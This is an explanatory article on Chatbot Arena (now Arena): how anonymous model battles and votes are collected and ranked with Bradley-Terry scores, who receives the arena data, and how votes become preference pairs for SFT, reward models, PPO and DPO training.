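# Training language models on chatbot arena votes and on simulated arena battles

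## What is a chatbot arena, and what does a vote record?

A chatbot arena is a website where people compare two anonymous language models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer. The best known is Arena, which a group of university researchers, most of them at UC Berkeley, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Arena uses the votes to rank models publicly, and the companies that build the models follow the ranking closely. Developers can also use the votes to train a model to write more like the preferred answers to real users' questions and less like the rejected ones. Some developers have built simulated arenas, in which a language model votes instead of a person, so a program can run millions of these comparisons, called battles, at low cost.

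### A battle, step by step

Suppose a visitor to Arena wants five suggestions for writing software with fewer bugs. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December post by LMSYS, the research group that ran Arena at the time, lists this request among users' prompts. Arena sets no questions, so the visitor types the request into an empty box. The platform picks two models, sends both the prompt and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". If neither stands out, the visitor can keep chatting with both before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of voters' rising standards, describes four voting buttons: one for each model, one for a tie and one for rejecting both answers as bad. The visitor learns which models wrote the answers only after voting. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the platform then draws a new anonymous pair, even if the visitor stays in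 the same chat.

Hiding the names keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote. Users can also pick two named models and compare them side by side, but Arena leaves those votes out of its ranking. Users can get around the anonymity by asking a model who made it. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the platform's founding paper, describes a keyword filter that counters this by removing conversations containing the name of a model or a company.

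The same paper explains why Arena asks people to choose between answers instead of grading them. Thousands of strangers won't grade by the same standard, and one person's seven out of ten is another's nine, but each of them can pick the answer they prefer. A vote therefore records which answer someone preferred, but not how good either answer was. The "both are bad" button provides a little of that missing information.

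After the battle, the platform stores the prompt, the two conversations, the two models' names and the verdict. The conversations tend to be short. In the data that Chiang and colleagues had gathered by January 2024, battles averaged 1.3 turns, with about 95 tokens in a prompt and 269 in an answer (a token is a word or a piece of one). So a voter typically judges one reply from each model, each perhaps two hundred words long. The platform doesn't record the voter's reason, but some later arenas ask for it. *DSArena* (2026) describes a platform that collects voters' reasons along with their votes on whole data-analysis reports. Its predecessors include Copilot Arena, which puts the comparison inside a programmer's editor, and SciArena, which takes questions about the scientific literature.

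To test how far a single vote can be trusted, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students rejudge 160 random battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's strongest model, and one of two weaker models. The students did not know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Their verdicts matched the original voters' in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the student and the opponent. Two students judging the same battles agreed with each other 79% of the time for one opponent and 90% for the other.

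Some of the disagreement is a difference in taste, because many prompts have no right answer. The paper attributes the rest, a gap of five to ten percentage points, mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The effect shows in the win rates, where voters picked the same overall winner as the two students, who read carefully, but by a smaller margin. Against the weakest opponent, Llama-2-13b, voters gave GPT-4-Turbo 81% of the battles, while the students gave it 89% and 87%. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, voters gave it 76%, and the students 83% and 89%. The sample is small, and it dates from a time when the gap between the best model and the others was easier to spot than today.

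### From Chatbot Arena to Arena

Arena began as a side project of LMSYS, a collaboration between researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The group had just trained an open chatbot called Vicuna and lacked a good way to compare it with other chatbots, because no program could reliably grade answers to open-ended questions. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues' *Chatbot Arena*, the launch post of May 2023, reported 4,700 votes on nine models from one week of voting, with Vicuna in first place. By January 2024 the platform had collected 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users on more than 50 models.

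In September 2024 Chatbot Arena moved to its own site, lmarena.ai. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented the move as a way to give it more independence. In 2025 the researchers turned it into a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which traded as LMArena and drew a million visitors a month, as McKay reported in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. In January 2026 the company shortened the name LMArena to Arena.

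Most of the votes are recent. The count passed 3 million in April 2025, two years after the launch. By the end of June 2026, Arena reported totals of more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, with over 10 million people using the site each month. Many users come for free access to the models, and they can't vote in the mode where they chat with a single model. Arena now also runs battles over images, video, web pages and search results, so the 82 million votes cover more than text.

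Voters are not paid. LMArena has argued that this makes the votes better, because people judge answers to questions they care about. That may well be true, but unpaid voters also have no particular reason to spend time checking facts. The company makes money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026.

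### From votes to a score

To rank models, Arena has to turn millions of separate verdicts into one number per model. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. The formula assigns each competitor a strength, s, and derives from two strengths the chance that one competitor beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

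When the two strengths are equal, A's chance is one half. As A's lead grows, e^(s_B − s_A) shrinks towards zero and A's chance approaches one. Only the difference between the strengths matters, so adding the same amount to every model's strength changes no prediction, and the zero point is arbitrary.

Arena publishes these strengths on the scale of the Elo ratings that chess players use. To convert a strength, one multiplies it by 400 and divides by the natural logarithm of 10, so that one unit of s becomes about 174 points, and then adds a constant so that the ratings come out as convenient positive numbers. The code from Arena's own notebook, which bryanyzhu (2024) reproduces in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, adds 1000. In terms of the ratings R the same formula reads:

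P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If model A is rated 1500 and model B is rated 1400, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to the power −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/(1 + 0.56) is about 0.64. With this 100-point lead, A should therefore win about 64% of its battles with B. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%.

Current leads are much smaller than that. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports Arena's overall ranking every week. For 16 to 22 November 2026, its *AI大模型周榜* (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points, another Google model second with 1520, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 22nd with 1488. By the formula, the leader should beat the runner-up 51% of the time and the 22nd model 56% of the time. On the first leaderboard of 2023, the nine models spanned 311 points, so the top model should have beaten the bottom one 86% of the time.

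Ranking models by the share of battles they win would be simpler but misleading, because models do not face the same opponents. At launch, LMSYS paired models that it expected to be close in strength. Later the platform concentrated votes on pairs with similar performance, where the outcome was least certain, and by 2025 it was showing new models and top-ranked models more often than others. If a model rated 1500 mostly meets its equals and wins 50% of its battles, while a model rated 1400 mostly meets models rated 1300 and wins 64%, a table of average win rates would put the weaker model on top.

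Fitting all the strengths jointly removes this distortion. A program searches for the set of strengths that makes the whole record of votes most probable. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins against the opponents it faced equals the number it won. (LMSYS explains that a tie counts as half a win and half a loss.) Beating a strong opponent therefore raises a model's strength more than beating a weak one. The joint fit also lets the platform compare two models that have never been paired, through opponents they share. This is necessary because, with hundreds of models, no site could collect enough votes on every pair. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C in 76% of battles, even if A and C have never been paired.

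In its first months, Arena used online Elo, the procedure familiar from chess, which updates two ratings after each game. The change in A's rating is K × (result − predicted chance), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a chosen constant. If K is 10, a model with a 36% predicted chance of winning gains 6.4 points when it wins. The procedure gives recent games more weight, which makes sense for chess players because their skill changes over time. A fixed version of a language model doesn't change, but its online rating still depended on the order in which votes arrived. LMSYS found the ratings too variable and switched to the Bradley-Terry fit in December 2023. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) gives a formal version of the difference: if true strengths exist, scores fitted to all votes at once converge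 to them, while online scores do not.

The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that researchers compared ranking systems and found the joint Bradley-Terry fit accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. When the numbers were uneven, a new model could look stronger than it was. The researchers preferred Glicko, a system from e-sports. LMArena has since added a correction to its ranking code that gives more weight to models with fewer battles, but this doesn't make up for votes that were never collected.

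Every Arena score comes with a margin of error. In its ranking for the first week of September 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505 ± 4 points from 72,099 votes. The two are effectively tied. Since November 2025, Arena has shown the best and worst ranks the margins allow next to each model's rank, and it treats two models as tied if those ranges overlap.

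The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model, which is only roughly true. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the open model Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the battles over Python game programming and 53% of those over film recommendations. These win rates correspond to Elo leads of nearly 600 points and about 23 points. Thirty prompts per topic is a small sample, and a version of GPT-4 is hardly a neutral judge, but chance alone would not produce a difference this large. A model's Arena score is therefore an average that depends on what Arena's users happen to ask.

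### The vocabulary of training

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At this point, the model can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer questions. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. Votes and battles are used at this stage.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. SFT needs only examples to imitate, so developers can use battles for it by keeping just the winning answers.

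Other methods also use the losing answer. They usually train on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. A vote for one answer over the other directly provides such a pair. Ties count towards the leaderboard but don't directly provide a pair.

A reward model is trained on many preference pairs to score any answer, with higher scores for the kind of answer that people chose. It can then stand in for the voters by scoring answers that no person has read. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method that uses these scores. The model being trained writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the model being trained in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains directly on the preference pairs, making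 the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely than they were before this training.

A model judge is a language model that a developer prompts, in ordinary words, to pick the better of two answers or to score each one. Any capable chatbot can serve as a model judge without the training on preference pairs that a reward model needs. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes model judges as a way to approximate human preferences that would otherwise be very costly to collect. In a simulated arena, a model judge decides every battle.

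### One vote, two uses

Arena needs little of the data from a battle to rank models. The sample program that LMArena published with its ranking code loads only the two models' names and the winner from a file of votes. It computes the scores and their margins from these three columns, without using the prompt or the answers.

Each score is based on thousands of votes, so the ranking can stay correct even if many votes are careless. If model A gives the better answer in 64% of its battles with model B, but voters pick the worse answer in a random quarter of all battles, A still wins 57%. Its lead shrinks from 100 points to about 49.

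Training depends on the texts in the record much more than on the models' names, because each vote serves as a lesson about one answer to one prompt. The mistaken quarter of the votes enters the training data as pairs in which the worse answer is labeled "chosen". A large enough collection will dilute random mistakes, but not those that many voters make in the same direction. The students' fact-checking at Berkeley suggests that overlooking a confident error is one of these shared mistakes. When an answer containing a false statement wins, it adds only one win to its model's total on the leaderboard, but in training, the false statement becomes part of the text that the next model learns to prefer.

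## Who gets the data from a public arena?

Training a model on battles requires the conversations as well as the votes, but Arena publishes only a small share of the conversations. Model developers get more, because a company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to that model, and Arena also gives developers data privately.

### The public datasets

LMSYS, and later Arena, released these collections from the text arena:

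| Dataset | Date | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena Conversations | July 2023 | 33,000 battles | Both conversations and the vote |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | September 2023 | 1 million conversations | Conversations without votes |
| Human Preference 55k | 2024 | 55,000 battles | Both conversations and the vote |
| Files for the ranking notebooks | Votes from April 2023 to August 2024 | About 1.9 million battles | Model names, winner and topic tags, no text |
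| Human Preference 100k | Votes from June to August 2024 | 106,000 battles | Both conversations and the vote |
| Human Preference 140k | July 2025 | 140,000 battles | Both conversations and the vote |

The four sets that combine text with votes hold at most 334,000 battles, or about 0.4% of Arena's 82 million votes of all kinds. The notebook files are much larger, but without the text they are useful only for ranking. LMSYS-Chat-1M has text but no votes, so a developer can take prompts from it but no preference pairs.

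The terms of the first release set the pattern for later ones. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, the 33,000 conversations came from more than 13,000 users and 20 models. To show how expensive such data is, LMSYS cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2, which Meta kept private. LMSYS listed training as a possible use, but told developers to filter the data before training a chatbot on it, because it had left in many offensive conversations for researchers to study. It also told them to follow each model's terms when using that model's answers. Some companies forbid the use of their models' output to build competing models, and a file of battles contains answers from many companies' models. A developer with LMSYS's permission may therefore still be barred from training on some of the answers.

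Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, an entry in a catalogue of evaluation data, lists the 140k set's licence as CC BY 4.0, which allows any use, including commercial training, as long as the user credits the source. LMArena (2025) collected the votes between 17 April and 25 July 2025. The data cover more than 100 languages, and slightly more than half are in English.

Developers who train on the 140k set can't assume that one model wrote all the answers in a conversation. Since LMArena redesigned its site in May 2025, a user who continues a conversation after voting gets a new pair of models, and both receive the previous winner's answer. About 30% of the votes in the set come from these later rounds. The earlier answers also seem to affect which model wins. LMArena found that Google's Gemini models won less often in later rounds, but that Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rate fell much less when the answer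 it inherited came from another Gemini model.

In its May 2025 policy, LMArena promised that from July it would publish all the votes behind its public leaderboard, with the models' names. It said only that it might share a portion of the prompts and answers, if users had consented. Under the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, Arena periodically shares "portions" of its data. Its largest later release, in early 2026, was its full history of published rankings, which contains no conversations. Academics can apply for more data. Arena offers selected research projects up to $50,000 and, in some cases, access to datasets under an agreement.

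### What model developers receive

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can keep every prompt Arena sends it, but it doesn't see the rival's answer or the vote. If another company hosts the model, as often happens with open-weight models (which anyone can download), the prompts go to that company instead.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) show that this stream is much larger than the data Arena hands over. Most of them worked at Cohere, a company with several models on the leaderboard. Cohere's servers logged 567,319 requests from the platform between November 2024 and April 2025. Over the year to March 2025, LMArena gave Cohere 43,729 battles with votes and complete conversations, under a rule that let a developer request 20% of the data involving its own models.

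The May 2025 policy had a similar limit for unreleased models, which developers can test on the platform under code names. After such a test, LMArena gave the developer the model's rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes. Developers who wanted to improve a model could also ask for early access to the data containing its answers. LMArena might label the opposing model "anonymous", but its name hardly matters for training.

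The April 2026 version gives no percentage. In it, Arena says it shares conversation data on unreleased models with their developers "to help them improve their models". Arena guarantees that at least one model in every battle is publicly available, and that at least 20% of battles involve only public models. Up to 80% of battles can therefore include an unreleased model whose developer may receive the conversation.

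Developers can also pay for data through AI Evaluations, a service LMArena began selling in September 2025. Customers get a detailed analysis of how a model performs with Arena's users, agreed delivery dates, and "representative samples of feedback data" for checking the results. LMArena expected customers to use all this to improve their models, but its announcement doesn't give the size of the samples or any rule about training on them. LMArena also promised to evaluate every model by the same method and to offer flexible prices to nonprofits and developers of open-weight models. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the service's annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, more than three times the December figure.

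### What users agree to

Arena tells its users about most of this, but they have to read several pages to find it. Arena says in its FAQ that it removes identifying details from conversations, then puts them into public research datasets and shares them with model developers. It also collects prompts from the modes that don't count towards the ranking.

Arena's *Privacy Policy* allows it to give users' content to AI developers for "evaluating, improving, and developing their products and services", and Arena warns that it doesn't necessarily control what the developers do with that content. Under the *Terms of Use Agreement*, users still own what they write, but they grant Arena a permanent licence to use it, earn money from it and pass the same rights on to others.

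Arena's promise to remove identifying details covers the data it shares after a conversation, but gives less protection to the prompts that developers receive during a battle. Arena warns in its privacy policy that the companies behind the models may access and use personal information that users type in, and it advises users to leave out anything sensitive.

### An audit of data access

Singh and colleagues estimated how much of the data each developer could collect, using several sources that covered 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, mainly between January 2024 and April 2025. By their estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models received 29.7%, and another 41 models with fully open-source licences received 8.9%. Proprietary models received the remaining 61.4%.

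These figures are shares of battles. Singh and colleagues had no record of what any company other than Cohere had received. They reasoned that 3 million votes required 6 million answers, so a company whose models gave 20.4% of those answers could have collected about 1.2 million prompts. Two companies can receive the same prompt, so the shares don't describe separate sets of data. The shares also don't show that a company kept the prompts or trained on them, though Singh and colleagues think it likely that some did.

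The method overestimates the share of data that goes to makers of open-weight models, because it counts prompts that may have gone to a hosting company instead. It also leaves out battles with unreleased models, which LMArena removed from the data it published, so companies that tested many such models probably collected more data than the method estimates.

Comparing one company with 83 models also makes the gap between types of model look wider than it is. If the other 119 models in the audit were all proprietary, each received about 0.52% of the data on average, compared with 0.36% for an open-weight model and 0.22% for an open-source one. The differences between developers are much greater. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, or 68 times as much as a group of academic and nonprofit labs that included Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and the Allen Institute for AI.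 Meta's Llama models count as open-weight, so one of the largest companies in the field received part of the open models' share.

### How private variants add data

A developer can enter several unreleased versions of a model at once, and each extra version brings in more prompts through its own battles. The platform's rules for choosing models strengthened this effect. Under the May 2025 policy, a new model had a sampling weight of 5 until it had collected 3,000 votes. After its release, the weight fell to 1, or to 3 if it ranked in the top ten. A new private version could therefore appear about five times as often as an older model outside the top ten.

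Singh and colleagues tried this with Cohere's models. They collected 5.9% of the prompts with one variant on the platform and 19.4% with three.

To find other companies' variants, the researchers wrote a program that visited the site from January to March 2025 and recorded 5,864 battles. It asked the anonymous models in each battle who had made them. From the replies, the researchers attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They could not attribute another 14. A model's statement about its maker can be wrong. Meta's count may also be higher than usual, because the period fell just before it released Llama 4. Outsiders would struggle to repeat this today because Arena's February 2026 terms forbid automated collection of data from the site, including model names.

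The same program recorded 100 battles on 28 February 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of them. The highest daily share for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. These are peaks from small samples, so they are poor estimates of exposure in a typical month.

Recent prompts are especially useful because users repeat them. In Cohere's logs, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again, word for word, in January 2025. A developer with one month's prompts has already seen some of the next month's test. Singh and colleagues ran a fine-tuning experiment to estimate how much such access helps, and found a large gain on prompts taken from Arena.

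### Arena's reply

Arena published a rebuttal in 2025. Much of it concerns whether private testing inflates a model's score, but three of its points relate to data access.

Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and said that its own figure for open models was 40.9%. Arena's figure includes open-weight models such as Llama and Google's Gemma, which Singh and colleagues count separately. Their two categories add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure, but the comparison is uncertain because Arena didn't specify whether its 40.9% was a share of battles or of models. The main complaint was about how much data went to each company, which neither total shows.

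Arena replied that any developer may submit as many private variants as the platform has room for, and that large labs submit more because they build more models. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI, so Cohere could get access once it asked. But Cohere had never tested a private variant before it began the experiments for the audit, and the researchers found no private variants from academic labs. The policy is open to everyone but helps only developers that know about it and have several models to enter.

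Arena also denied that its policy was secret, noting that on 1 March 2024 it had published rules for testing unreleased models. But in the same reply it promised to "explicitly state" in a later version that developers could test several variants. That permission became explicit only after the criticism, in the May 2025 policy.

Cohere and Arena both had an interest in the outcome. Cohere competes with the companies it accused of having an advantage, and Arena depends on those companies for models and, since September 2025, for revenue.

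### Should Arena release everything?

Singh and colleagues proposed a public limit on each developer's private variants, for example three at a time, and a fairer way of choosing which models appear. Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, doubted that limits would be enough. Companies that already had a lot of data would keep it, those with more public models would still collect faster, and the richest could buy preference data elsewhere. He proposed that LMArena release all its data, so that every developer could train on the same collection. With so much available to everyone, any extra data a rich company bought would add little.

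His argument depends on the difference between training on the test set (learning the answers to a test's exact questions) and training on the test task (practising the kind of work the test measures). Arena's users keep writing new prompts, so he considers training on old battles to be practice, which he thinks is unfair only when some developers get much more of it than others. The repeated prompts in Cohere's logs weaken this argument a little, because a small part of the practice material does reappear in the test.

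Privacy is a harder problem, and Dominguez-Olmedo doesn't discuss it. Software that removes names and addresses will miss some of them in millions of conversations, and nobody can withdraw a public dataset once others have copied it. Arena would also give away material it now supplies to paying customers. The release of votes that LMArena promised for July 2025 avoids both problems, but it leaves out the text that developers need for training. Companies that run their own models receive the prompts on the day users write them, so even a complete release would leave them with an advantage unless it came quickly.

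## How are votes turned into training data?

A developer can't train on a file of battles straight away, because some records contain personal details or abuse, others are duplicates, and many end without a winner. Suppose the Arena visitor who asked for five suggestions for writing software with fewer bugs voted for Model A's answer. That record has to pass several checks before it becomes a preference pair.

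### From a vote to a preference pair

LMArena's 140,000-battle release has one row per vote. Each row contains the conversations, the verdict, any earlier rounds of the session, and tags such as "math" or "creative writing".

Cleaning starts with personal data. If a visitor pasted in a bug report with a colleague's name and email address, the whole conversation should be removed. LMSYS tried to follow this rule in its first release. Practice varies more for offensive material. LMSYS left many of these conversations in and attached labels from OpenAI's moderation filter and its own classifier. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, removed the conversations that OpenAI's filter flagged. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to raise a reward model's score.) They were building a test for reward models, but a training set needs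 much the same cleaning. They drew 50,000 battles from Arena so that 20 selected models appeared equally often, removed duplicates, personal data and flagged conversations, and sampled 16,038 pairs from the rest.

Developers also have to decide what counts as a duplicate. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a family of open reward models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) discarded a record only if the conversation, the chosen answer and the rejected answer all matched another record, so a second visitor's identical request stays in the data if the models answered it differently. They also deleted any record that shared a run of 13 words with a prompt in one of their tests. This check matters more for Arena data than for most other data, because several popular tests consist of prompts from Arena.

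Filtering out broken answers can remove a large part of the data. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) started with 84,402 arena preference pairs for *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon. They had 53,502 left after dropping those with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate answers.

If the visitor had voted for a tie, the developer could drop the record or count it as half a win for each answer, as Arena does in its ranking. A reward model trained on half-wins learns to give the two answers equal scores. A "both bad" vote doesn't fit this scheme, because it gives no reason to prefer or imitate either answer. The prompt is still useful as an example of a request that two models handled badly.

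A preference pair needs two answers to the same prompt, but in longer conversations the two models may be answering different histories. When a user chats with both models before voting, each model's later replies follow its own earlier ones. The histories can also differ in rounds that follow a tie or a "both bad" vote, because there is no winning answer to pass on and each new model continues from the previous answer on its own side. A developer can treat each whole conversation as one long answer or keep only the battles in which both models saw the same text. The second option loses little data, since most votes in the release are the first of their session, although one session had 118 votes.

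### Using the prompt or the winning answer

A developer can ignore the vote and keep only the prompt. A strong model then writes a new answer to the request for five suggestions, and the prompt and answer become an example for SFT. NVIDIA did this for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a small open model. It took prompts from LMSYS and from WildChat, another public collection of chatbot conversations, and had three open-weight models answer them. The model that wrote an answer then played the user to continue the conversation. This method discards the voter's preference, but the new answers can be much better than those in a file from 2023 or 2024, and the developer avoids training on text from companies that forbid it.

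Fine-tuning on the winning answer uses only a little of the information in a battle. The developer discards the losing answer and trains the target model to reproduce the winning one, token by token. If the battle comes from a later round of a conversation, the earlier answers should serve only as context, because other models wrote them and the vote wasn't about them. The method's weakness is that an answer needs to beat only one opponent to win, so the better of two poor answers becomes an example to imitate. The target model also learns nothing about what was wrong with the losing answer.

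### Training a reward model

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. Developers usually train it with the Bradley-Terry formula that Arena uses for its ranking, except that the strengths now belong to single answers instead of models:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, as *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) sets out:

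loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives Model A's answer 1.2 and Model B's 0.5. The gap is 0.7, so the predicted chance that the visitor prefers A is σ(0.7), or 0.67. The loss is −log 0.67, or 0.40, if the visitor voted for A, and −log 0.33, or 1.10, if the visitor voted for B.

Each training step changes the rewards in proportion to the probability the model gave to the outcome the voter didn't choose, which is 0.33 after a vote for A and 0.67 after a vote for B. So if A's answer is better, one careless vote for B changes the rewards twice as much as one correct vote for A. Only the number of votes offsets this. If two thirds of voters prefer answers like A's, the changes in the two directions cancel when the gap between the rewards reaches 0.7, and the rewards settle there. The gap therefore reflects how often people prefer one kind of answer rather than how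 much better it is.

As with Arena scores, only differences between rewards matter, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing by itself. For this reason, Chang and colleagues warn against comparing average rewards between datasets. Training usually stops after one pass through the data because reward models of this type overfit if they are trained on the same pairs again, as *RLBFF* (2025) notes.

PPO or a similar method then uses the finished reward model to train the target model to maximise this quantity:

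average reward − β × KL(target model, starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the target model's answers have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets how heavily training penalizes this drift. Without the penalty, the target model could learn to write strange text that the reward model overrates. *CHARM* (2025) also addresses overrating, using Arena's aggregate scores to correct reward models that score particular models' answers too highly.

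### Training directly on the pair

DPO's loss follows from this same objective, and *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) outlines the derivation. For any reward r, the model that maximises the quantity above gives an answer this probability:

π(answer) = π_ref(answer) × e^(r/β) / Z

Here π_ref is the starting model's probability, and Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. The two answers in a pair share a prompt, so they share Z, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

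loss = −log σ(β [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))])

At the start of training, the target model and the starting model are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of Model A's answer by 5 and lowered that of Model B's by 2, the implied rewards are 0.5 and −0.2. The gap is again 0.7, so the predicted preference is 0.67 and the loss is 0.40. Over an answer of 250 tokens, a rise of 5 makes each token only about 2% more likely on average.

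The loss would be the same if the two log-probabilities had fallen by 1 and by 8. DPO lowers the loss by widening the gap between the answers, which can happen even when both become less likely. A falling loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the target model has become more likely to write what the visitor chose.

### What is peculiar to arena votes

Each arena prompt usually gets one vote. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that in the 140,000-battle set, the same prompt is almost never given to more than one pair of models. If two thirds of people would prefer Model A's answer, the data still contains only one vote, for "A" or "B". A developer also can't learn much about any one voter's habits, because the 16,038 pairs that Frick and colleagues selected came from 6,120 people, fewer than three pairs each on average.

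The record also omits the reason for the vote. The visitor may have liked the advice, the layout or just one of the five tips, and training reinforces all of these together. Liu and colleagues collected their human labels differently. For each pair, a language model drafted a description of what a good answer should contain, and human annotators checked and edited it. The annotators also had to look up facts with a search engine and have code run before they gave a verdict. This takes far more work than a vote, but it makes the meaning of the label much clearer.

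The answers in an arena battle normally come from models other than the target model, so they may not show the mistakes it makes. Suppose Model B lost because it recommended a testing tool that doesn't exist. If the target model never invents tools, training it to avoid this mistake achieves nothing. Its own fault may be that its suggestions are too vague, and the pair contains no example of that.

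Researchers call answers from the target model on-policy and answers from other models off-policy. To get on-policy pairs, a developer has the target model write several answers to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and labels the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version that generates new answers at every training step, so that the pairs reflect the model as it changes. Constant sampling and judging takes a lot of computation, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which developers generate one batch of on-policy pairs before training and mix it with existing data.

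Experiments mostly favour training a model on its own (on-policy) answers. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO, first on its own answers and then on answers from another model, aya-3B. With its own answers, it improved in 10 of 14 settings. With aya-3B's, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing, though DPO still did better than SFT on those answers. The paper attributes the gap to which model wrote the answers rather than to their quality, although aya-3B is the smaller model.

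Better answers from another model don't necessarily solve the problem. *InCo-DPO* (2025) tried pairs in which the chosen answer always came from a stronger model and the rejected one from the target model, leaving out pairs in which the target model's answer had the higher reward. The result was worse than with purely on-policy pairs. The researchers suspect that the rule distorted the preferences, because the target model's answer could never win.

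*P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that read images, makes the stronger claim that DPO can't teach a model an answer it would never have written. Strictly, this applies only to answers with a probability of zero, and a language model gives every text some probability. But the claim holds in practice, because an answer whose log-probability DPO raises from −600 to −595 is still extremely unlikely.

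This may be less of a problem for arena data than for other data, because many arena prompts are open-ended. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that on-policy answers helped mainly on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics, and made little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing.

A reward model avoids part of the difficulty. It learns from other models' answers but then scores the target model's own, so the target model trains on its own mistakes. However, the reward model must now distinguish between answers that are more alike than those in most battles. Frick and colleagues tested this with up to 32 answers per prompt from a single model. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the best reward model of 2024 picked the correct one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also trained models with nine reward models and compared the results.

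### Predicting which model will win

In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) used votes to train language models to read a prompt and predict how the competing models would rank on it. The training data includes the prompts, the competing models' names and the votes, but not the answers.

The method, P2L for short, starts from an ordinary chat model of between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that returns a strength for each of 130 models. For the request about software bugs, P2L might return 0.9 for Model A and 0.2 for Model B. The gap of 0.7 again means a 67% chance that A wins and a loss of 0.40 if it does. For a poem, P2L might reverse the order. If it returned the same strengths for every prompt, they would produce Arena's usual ranking.

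P2L doesn't need thousands of votes on every topic, because it can apply what it learns from one prompt to similar ones. Questions about the database language SQL, for example, make up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts, so Arena would have to collect around a million votes in total to get the 3,000 to 5,000 needed for a stable ranking for SQL alone.

P2L can also learn from votes on all four buttons. One version includes a number for how likely the prompt is to produce a tie. To handle "both bad" votes, the researchers added an imaginary bad model with a strength of zero. The weaker the two real models are relative to it, the more likely voters are to reject both. This gives the strengths some absolute meaning, which Arena scores don't have.

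The researchers trained P2L on up to 1.5 million votes and tested it on 41,507 held-out comparisons among 34 widely used models. They compared its average loss on the actual votes with that of two simple predictors, a coin toss and Arena's overall ranking. The best P2L model improved on the ranking several times as much as the ranking improved on the coin toss. P2L's predictions also got better with more training votes and larger models. The overall ranking is evidently a weak guide to a single vote, and the prompt supplies much of the information the ranking lacks.

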